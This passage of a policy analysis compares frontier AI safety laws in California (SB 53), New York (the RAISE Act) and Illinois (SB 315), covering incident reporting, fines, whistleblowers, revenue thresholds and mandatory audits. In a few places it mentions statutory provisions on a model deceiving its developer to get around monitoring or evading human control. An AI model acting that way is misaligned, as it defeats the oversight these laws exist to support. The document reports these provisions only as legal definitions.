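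The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the signed law keeps the lower number. The alternative threshold, more than $1 billion in damage, stayed the same.

The committee's most ambitious addition was a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework and identify any parts of the framework too unclear to judge compliance. The attorney general would receive a summary. The committee chose 2030 because commenters on the working group's draft had warned that the auditing industry was immature.

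In one July amendment, the committee narrowed the bill to spare start-ups, exempting developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. The working group had advised against thresholds of this kind.

### What the legislature removed

The cuts came in two rounds. On August 29, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved amendments that entered the text on September 2. The full Assembly amended the bill again on September 5. LegiScan records no later amendments, so the September 5 text is the one Newsom signed.

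The California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 2 version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), already gives the revenue threshold as $500 million. It also repeats, almost word for word, the July list of additions based on the working group's report, but omits the audits. Both changes therefore seem to have been made in the first round.

The same analysis opens by saying that the bill "requires operators of computing clusters to obtain specified information relating to customers". SB 1047 contained such a duty, but neither the July text of SB 53 nor the signed law does. The analysis does not list it among the bill's major provisions, and the privacy committee's later list of cuts omits it. The opening sentence is probably left over from an older summary, so it is weak evidence that the legislature dropped a safeguard in September.

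The floor amendments sent the bill back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At the hearing on September 11, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns".

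One item on the list, "narrowing and refining various definitions", includes a larger change to the treatment of cyberattacks than the wording suggests. The July draft counted the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. Under the signed law, a cyberattack can count towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang uses a model to help shut down a region's hospitals but directs each step itself, the clause does not cover the attack, and the developer's framework need not address the risk. Expert-level help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons still counts, even when a person is in charge.

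The law also adds an exemption for risks from information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. This exemption is better justified because it follows the working group's advice to legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to existing tools such as search engines.

The higher revenue threshold reduced the number of companies with full duties, but the September text gave basic duties to some developers that the July bill had left out. A company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP must now publish a short report with each release, covering, for example, the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. The revenue test now includes affiliates, so a laboratory can't avoid the full duties by being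 a small subsidiary of a high-revenue company.

The signed law requires developers to publish less than the July bill would have. The bill would have required them to publish their reasons for releasing each model, the limitations of the assessments behind the decision, and any constraints they had placed on outside evaluators. The law instead requires summaries of the risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Under the law, they send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the office keeps them confidential.

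The July 8 text already allowed developers to redact trade secrets, so this right was not a concession made in September. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, nevertheless lists it among the ways the final law is weaker. Developers must describe and justify what they remove, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Stolen weights and other incidents

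The July bill required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The signed law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model therefore has no duty under SB 53 to tell California until someone is hurt, and by then the thieves may have run the model without safeguards for months. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report such a theft, even if no one is hurt.

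A separate rule requires developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the rule does not cover a theft that has not yet injured anyone, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident" and such a theft isn't one.

Three other changes narrowed the duty to report:

- A loss of control that damages only property no longer counts.
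- A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if its behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers must still report such a case before any harm occurs.
- Developers no longer have to report the first time a model crosses one of their danger thresholds.

The last deletion matters most when a developer finds that its own model is dangerous. The July version would have required the developer to tell the attorney general within 15 days. Under the signed law, the state may first learn of the finding from a quarterly summary or the public report at release.

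The law's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes theft of model weights that causes property damage. That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, so it doesn't widen the duty to report.

### The smaller maximum fine

The top fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, but in the July bill the higher maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly endangered people more than once. In the table, a "dangerous" violation is one that creates a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

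| Violation by a large developer | Maximum on July 17 | Maximum in the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

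The maximum fine therefore rose for most violations. The law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so the fine for a late document should still be far less than $1 million. But the cut benefits the worst offenders. The companies concerned spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so a $1 million fine is unlikely to change whether they release a model.

### A duty to follow one's own framework

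The law's central clause requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" were missing from the July text but appeared by September 2, making this part of the bill firmer while others weakened. The change may have been mostly a clarification, since Bauer-Kahan had already said in July that developers would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The final text also explicitly allows a fine for breaching the framework.

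SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard they did not write, by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk even if the developer's own policy allowed it. Under SB 53, the attorney general checks whether a company followed its own written policy.

One company's framework might rule out releasing any model that gives a novice effective help with a biological weapon, while a rival's might require only that senior managers review the test results and weigh them against the expected benefits. If both companies find that their newest model gives such help and both release it, the first has broken the law. The second has complied, provided its managers held the review and it made the required disclosures, even though its model is just as dangerous.

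A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not expressly require publication before the change takes effect, so a developer could apparently relax a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

This approach still has advantages over a voluntary promise. The attorney general can seek a fine before anyone is hurt, without proving that a model was dangerous. A company can weaken its framework under SB 53, but it is much harder to do so quietly. In a press release on the California Senate website, Wiener presented the bill as a way to codify companies' existing commitments and create a level playing field. Anthropic made a related argument in its letter of support, warning that competition could otherwise tempt laboratories to cut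 back their safety and disclosure programmes.

The deleted audits would have addressed the duty's main weaknesses, since the auditor was to check whether the company complied with its framework and whether the framework was clear. Without them, the attorney general has to rely on insiders, outside researchers and the company's own statements. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but an exemption added in September covers statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

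Wiener also chose not to make developers liable for harm caused by their models. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* points out that this differs from SB 1047. SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue, but its duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws, so it does not shield developers from existing law. An injured person could still sue for negligence, and might use a breach of the company's framework as evidence. The law gives the attorney general no express power to seek a court order against a release. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", which the law does not require.

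### The late whistleblower changes

In July, the bill protected employees in any role, along with contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. A separate clause covered outside firms that helped developers assess such risks. Between September 2 and September 5, the legislature limited the new protections to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act therefore does not protect an outside tester who reports a dangerous model to the attorney general.

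The Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm if insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi said the sponsors took these concerns seriously and tried to strike a balance. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. A spokesman acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and advocates but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. These accounts show that companies had access to Wiener's team, but not which of them, if any, proposed the new definition.

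The article is right that the law protects fewer people, but it overstates the limits on what they can report. The law protects safety employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Neither condition requires that anyone has been hurt, yet the article describes reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected unless they predict a catastrophe. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether the protection applied before harm, he answered, "I think it would be before or after", which fits the text. The threshold is still high, since a danger that might kill ten people does not qualify unless the developer has also violated the act.

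Employees outside safety roles keep their general right under California's Labor Code to report violations of law. That right is more useful now that SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Releasing a model in defiance of the framework can now violate SB 53, so an engineer outside a safety role who reports it should be protected.

The signed law also keeps some of the July bill's strong protections for safety employees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to any employee who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

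### The companies' arguments

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill after the September cuts unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 5 text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they argued that a state office holding summaries of frontier models' dangers would attract hackers and foreign adversaries. This concern is serious, and the law addresses it by restricting access to the summaries and exempting them from public records requests. But the concern is a reason to keep reports confidential, and does little to justify leaving stolen weights out of them.

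The groups also objected that 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts of an incident. The law largely meets this objection by letting developers amend their reports later. The groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The legislature had just removed the July bill's shorter correction period, so the final text was stricter than that bill on this point.

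Their argument about coverage would have led to a broader law. Citing the working group and the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, they wrote that small companies can build dangerous models and that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, objected to the burden on start-ups and to rules for speculative harms. It also criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but SB 53 had no such threshold. The $100 million figure in the July text referred to annual revenue.

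The audit requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, and the legislature could have postponed it again if the industry was still not ready. The shortage of qualified auditors, the most familiar argument against compulsory audits, therefore does not explain their removal well.

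## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten after the legislature passed it

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on December 19, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace nearly all of it with language based on California's SB 53. The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, does not include this prohibition.

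Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the Assembly version to March 5, 2025. Gounardes introduced the matching Senate bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on March 27. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with little human involvement.

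### What the legislature cut before passage

The March bill required each large developer to have a third party audit its compliance every year and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. It also protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who warned the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. A company planning its first very large training run would have needed a basic safety framework before starting.

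All three provisions were in the New York State Senate's June 3 draft but gone by the June 9 draft. (The dates come from Open States, a site that tracks legislation.) Later that week, the legislature passed the June 9 text, which is the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). So the legislature itself removed the audits and the whistleblower section, six months before Hochul proposed any changes. The bill texts do not show who asked for the cuts.

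Some later accounts get this wrong. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists both provisions as parts of the original law that the 2026 amendments dropped. The firm apparently used the June 3 draft as its baseline instead of the passed text, since its description of the "original" matches that draft, including a $5 million cost test for large developers that the passed text no longer had.

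The legislature made several less visible changes in the same week. The passed text dropped the June 3 draft's requirement that safety frameworks be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. When a person used a model to cause harm, the earlier drafts held the developer responsible if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The passed text also required those activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse to be foreseeable and preventable.

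By June 3, fixed limits had already replaced the March bill's percentage-based fines. The March bill set the maximum at 5% of the developer's total compute cost for training frontier models, or 15% for a repeat violation. The new limits were $10 million and $30 million. This raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training compute and lowered it for those that had spent more. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March bill.

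One June edit made the bill stricter by requiring developers to describe how they tested whether a model could evade human control or become more dangerous when run with more computing power. The legislature kept that requirement in the text it passed.

### How a governor can renegotiate a passed bill

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains how chapter amendments work. The governor tells legislative leaders and the sponsor what changes she wants in return for her signature. If they agree, she signs the bill as passed, and the leaders introduce a second bill that makes the changes. Hochul has used this method more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven bills sent to her.

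The governor also has considerable control over the timing. The state constitution gives her 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 if the legislature is out of session. But by custom, lawmakers hold a bill back until she asks for it, so she can wait until late December, when the sponsors must accept her terms or risk a veto and start again the next year. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that she was acting on more than 100 bills before the new year, after weeks of negotiating chapter amendments with lawmakers.

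No law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, though according to MultiState no legislature has broken such a deal. New York lawmakers could therefore have kept the bar on deployment by doing nothing in 2026, but they would presumably have lost the governor's trust in every later negotiation.

New York had also rewritten an earlier technology bill after the legislature passed it. The LOADinG Act, on automated decision-making in government, passed in 2024, and chapter amendments "significantly narrowed" it before Hochul signed it, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

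### The December proposal and the deal

Hochul sent her proposed changes to the legislature on December 9. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, first reported that the governor wanted to replace the bill's entire text with that of California's SB 53, with minimal changes. Bloomberg Government, whose reporters saw the document, confirmed in *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) that the proposal closely mirrored SB 53 and would remove key provisions the technology industry opposed.

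Press accounts of the proposal differ on incident reporting. Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cites a person familiar with the talks who said the proposal dropped a requirement to report security incidents. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* describes a reporting requirement with a 15-day deadline. Both could be right, because SB 53 requires reports of some incidents but not of a model's theft if nobody is hurt.

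According to City & State, Hochul at first treated her draft as a best offer, and talks stalled when the sponsors could not accept it. The final deal kept her draft as the base and added several provisions the sponsors wanted. In the table, "apparently" marks points inferred from the reported resemblance to SB 53.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
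|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment despite an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Who has full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | The same | Apparently those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Apparently no | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
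| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | Apparently $1 million for both | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | Apparently no | No express power |

### What the public could see

The bill that Hochul signed on December 19 still banned the deployment of dangerous models. Its negotiators had already agreed to delete that ban, but lawmakers did not introduce the replacement bill until January 6, 2026, in the Assembly and two days later in the Senate.

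The sponsors' own announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), mixes up versions of the act. It gives the June bill's number but describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which that bill did not create. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warns readers that it analyses the promised amendments and not the statute "as literally enacted". AGORA's summary, by contrast, still lists the ban as part of the enacted law.

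Hochul's signing memo described the agreed changes, but it was not a reliable guide to the final wording. The memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentions a clause on models modified by an unaffiliated company, which would let the original developer explain in an incident report how little it knew. The amended law has no such clause.

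The Senate passed the second bill by 58 votes to 1 on January 28, and the Assembly passed it on March 11, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The votes are weak evidence of what legislators thought of the ban, because their leaders had already promised to pass the bill.

Read literally, the two texts also seem to have left New York with a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous frontier models for about a week in March 2026. The June text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which would have been about March 19. The replacement moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until March 27.

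### The bar on deployment

The ban had kept the same wording from March to June 2025. It covered a company's own use of its model as well as public release, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. It applied to models that would create an unreasonable risk, whether or not the developer thought they would, so the attorney general could have argued in court that the developer had misjudged the danger. MultiState instead described the ban as applying to models that the developer itself "determines" would create such a risk.

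The amendments also removed a second conduct duty, which required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risk before deployment. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as SB 53 does.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that no safeguard reliably prevents this. Under the June text, releasing the model would have been illegal, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release and sought a fine of up to $10 million. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, whether the developer can release the model depends on its own framework. If the framework rules out the release and the developer goes ahead, it can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Otherwise it can release the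 model, provided it publishes a summary of what it found.

The ban would have been harder to enforce than this example suggests. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and once the legislature removed the audits and the whistleblower section, the attorney general had few ways to learn of a dangerous model before its release. Developers had to keep detailed records of their tests but did not have to send them to anyone. Still, the ban could have worked without a lawsuit, because a company's lawyers could have told its executives that a release was illegal. That is a stronger objection than saying it would look bad in a published summary.

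### Revenue instead of training cost

The June text imposed full duties on any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. The amended law instead sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates.

City & State points out that many AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenue. The June text would have imposed full duties on a start-up that spends $300 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but has few paying customers. The amended law imposes on it only the basic duties that California gives smaller developers, and does not require a safety framework.

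The revenue test excludes well-funded newcomers now, but the amended law may cover established companies for longer. The June definition of a frontier model, like SB 1047's, also required a training run that cost more than $100 million, so a rich company's new models could have fallen below the threshold as computing got cheaper. The amended law has no cost test, so those models would stay covered.

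The amendments also removed, with less notice, the definition's separate test for distilled models. The June text covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Under the amended law, only the quantity of computing matters. A large developer could distil a dangerous model into a smaller one using less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the smaller model would fall outside the law even if it was just as good at designing pathogens.

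### The 72-hour rule

The sponsors' best-known success was the deadline for incident reports. According to City & State, Hochul's draft gave companies 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The amended law gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

The amended law, however, defines incidents more narrowly. The June text required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use, or a critical failure of its safety controls whenever the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's shorter list, in which theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

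Under the June text, a company would probably have had 72 hours to report a stolen model that had hurt nobody. Now it doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt, so whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days makes no difference in that case.

### What the amendments added

Some of the language from California is stronger than the June text it replaced. Large developers must regularly send the state the same summaries of risks from internal use that California requires, and the June text had no similar requirement. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The amended law expressly makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework, whereas the June text only required companies to "implement" one.

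The sponsors also won several provisions that California's law lacks. City & State reports that developers must describe in "detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas Hochul's draft would have required them only to describe how they "approach" it. The wording matters because the whole law now depends on the framework.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services is probably the most important addition. It receives the reports, charges large developers for its running costs and can write rules to implement the law. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as making companies send it their frameworks. The office could use that power to restore some of the disclosure that the amendments removed, but the power doesn't obviously extend to banning a release.

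Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, listing their business addresses, contacts and major owners, and renew it at least every two years. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day. Deploying a model can therefore still break New York law, but that depends on whether the developer has a current statement, not on how dangerous the model is.

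### The argument for identical rules

Hochul defended the rewrite mainly by arguing for consistency between states. In a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, she said the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" and giving companies clearer expectations across states.

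This argument is a good one when applied to definitions. If New York and California define a frontier model differently, a developer has to run two sets of calculations and may have to write two frameworks about the same model, without making anyone safer. Cooley concludes that the alignment makes a single compliance programme feasible, although companies still have to account for the differences.

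The argument about conflicting and duplicate rules is much weaker for the ban on deployment. The ban neither made California's law harder to obey nor added work without adding protection. California does not require anyone to release a dangerous model, so a developer could have obeyed both states' laws by withholding it. The ban would have prevented a company from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that restriction would have been the same whatever other states did.

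A better version of the argument is that a developer would be unlikely to release a model everywhere except New York, so one state would in effect decide for the whole country. This is a real concern about democratic authority, but it applies to any state rule stricter than its neighbours', including the 72-hour deadline, which companies may well adopt as their general practice. Hochul accepted the stricter deadline, a new regulator to receive the reports, and higher fines for repeat violations, but not a restriction on releasing models.

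The amended act has no whistleblower protections of its own, and the goal of matching SB 53 doesn't explain their absence either, because SB 53 has a chapter on them. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general employment law, which the amended act leaves in place.

Copying California also lets the first state to legislate set the standard for the rest. New York could not raise California's standard, so matching it meant lowering its own. Bores rejected the idea that SB 53 was "the ceiling on AI safety" and called it "merely a first step".

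Hochul's other objection better explains why the ban was removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memo, which said the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the ban, which, like SB 1047's, depended on the undefined word "unreasonable". Deleting the ban was the simplest solution, but it removed the most protection. Lawmakers could instead have defined the term, or required each company to set a limit in its framework beyond which it would not release a model, much as the EU's Code of Practice does.

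Bores, a sponsor of the bill, attributed the rewrite to pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Gounardes, also a sponsor, told City & State that tech and venture capital had tried "to literally write their own AI safety laws". Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups had urged the state to mirror SB 53 more closely. Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against Bores's campaign for Congress. It also donated to Hochul's re-election campaign, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

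Hochul's draft gave the industry most of what it had asked for. The lobbying may not have caused this, because a governor who thought the ban unworkable might have adopted California's text anyway. The bill also had considerable support, including from labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

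The sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, both presented the deal as a victory despite the losses, and Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country". It is stronger than SB 53 on deadlines, fines for repeat violations and supervision, but weaker on whistleblowers. Unlike the bill the legislature had passed six months earlier, it does not forbid developers from releasing a model they know to be dangerous.

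## Illinois's SB 315, which kept mandatory outside audits

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year. New York's legislature had cut such a requirement from the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California's dropped one from SB 53 about three months later. In Illinois, the audit was in the bill's first frontier AI text, filed on May 11, 2026, and it was still there when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6. (The law firm briefing Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7, but Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) came out on July 6.)

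### Two earlier bills

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, had filed two frontier AI bills on February 3. One of them, SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), did not require outside audits. It copied California's SB 53 so closely that one clause still mentioned incident reports "to the State of California".

The other, *SB3261* (2026), did require audits. Its official synopsis matches that of HB 4705, a bill by Representative Daniel Didech, who later became SB 315's chief House sponsor. HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so "would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk". It would also have required them to write a safety framework that would prevent such risk if carried out successfully.

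SB 315 combined the California text with a yearly audit and left out the ban. It also adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations. The signed law is much stronger than SB 3312 and clearly weaker than HB 4705. Compared with SB 315's own May 11 text, it is stronger in some places and weaker in others.

### How the audit works

The audit requirement applies to companies above the thresholds that California and New York use for their full duties, which are 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. A company that first crosses those thresholds after the audits begin has 90 days before the requirement applies to it.

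The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The act does not require the state to license or approve auditors, and it sets no penalty for an auditor that misreports. California's SB 1047 would have allowed penalties for auditors that knowingly misreported.

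The auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the act, which contains most of the act's safety and disclosure duties. These duties largely repeat SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of internal risk assessments and misleading statements. The safety framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights. The audit does not formally cover the duty to report incidents, because that duty is in a different section.

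The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor's report describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

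Audits begin on January 1, 2028. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

### What the May amendments changed

The May 11 text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), replaced a bill on predatory loans (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315) including organisational requirement*, 2026). Eight days later, Edly-Allen filed a complete rewrite, a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which made all the changes to the audit clause.

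| Part of the audit | May 11 text | Signed law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | A year's less protection, but more workable |
| Auditor's qualifications | Must follow "best practices" | Competence and independence rules | Stronger |
| Breaches to report | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations | Weaker |
| Details of how the audit was done | None required | Staff, methods and conflicts of interest | Stronger |
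| Protection of secrets during the audit | No provision | Developer may restrict copying and note-taking | More workable, but open to abuse |
| Publication | No deadline | Within 30 days, with a summary | Stronger |
| State's access to the report | Almost unredacted, on request | Redacted | Weaker |
| Private lawsuits | Not mentioned | Act creates no right to sue | Little change |

The later start is defensible, because the May 11 text would have given developers less than six months after the signing to find auditors in a field that has few of them. But the rewrite also postponed the duty to have a safety framework until 2028, which a shortage of auditors doesn't justify. The practical loss is probably small, because California already requires companies of this size to publish and follow a framework.

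The rules on auditors made the duty stronger and easier to apply. The May 11 text called for an "independent audit" without defining independence, so a developer could have argued that a firm in which it held shares qualified. The new rules prevent that argument, but they do not remove the commercial pressure on an auditor that hopes its client will hire it again.

To protect proprietary information, SB 315 lets developers require on-site review and forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes. An auditor may see the results of weapons-related tests or the details of how a company guards its model weights, and a leak could be dangerous. But a developer that used all of these powers could make a thorough audit very hard, and the act gives the auditor no procedure for objecting. The auditor's main recourse is the report, which must describe the information reviewed.

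The state's reduced access to the report is the most serious loss. Under the May 11 text, the attorney general could have asked for the full report, with redactions only where federal law required them. Under the signed law, the developer may also redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Since the state automatically receives a redacted copy, its right to ask for one now adds very little. An official investigating whether a company broke its own framework could find the relevant page redacted, and would presumably need a court order or general investigative powers to read it. HB 4705 would have let the attorney general inspect the unredacted report. Concern about public disclosure doesn't explain the change well, because the same rewrite exempted unredacted reports from public records requests.

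The narrower reporting of breaches is a smaller loss, since an audit report doesn't need to list every web page published late. But the auditor now decides which breaches are material and may leave out a series of small ones, which can be the first sign that a company has stopped taking its framework seriously.

The added clause on private lawsuits was a smaller concession than it appears. In both texts, only the attorney general could sue for penalties over breaches of the safety and audit duties, and neither gave victims a new right to sue. The clause stops courts from inferring such a right. Injured people can still sue for negligence, as under SB 53, and might use a published audit as evidence.

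Another change keeps a weaker federal scheme from replacing the audit. The May 11 text let the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. The signed law extends this option to the whole act, but only for federal rules that require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The federal audits must also cover incident reporting, although the Illinois audit does not. Congress could still pre-empt the act.

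Two short amendments followed, and neither changed the audit requirement. One removed a sentence limiting local rules on commercial AI disclosures. The other removed language that would have exempted a model's original developer from responsibility for versions modified by unaffiliated companies.

### The votes and the industry's position

The Senate's Executive Committee backed the rewrite 13–0 (vote record for *Senate Bill No. 315*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it without amendment 110–0 on May 27 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The sponsors included the Republican leaders of both chambers. These votes were on the whole bill, most of which California and New York had already enacted, so they don't show how a separate vote on audits would have gone.

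*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that legislators modelled the bill on those two states' laws "at the urging of industry lobbyists", who wanted a "de facto" national standard. OpenAI has called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws first and a national standard grows out of them. For a company that operates everywhere, matching state laws are the best alternative to a federal law.

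That argument supports the shared template but does not explain the audit, which neither of the other two states requires. Two law firms therefore described the act in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that it reinforced a common state model, which fits its definitions and thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, described it as an addition to an emerging patchwork, which fits the audit requirement.

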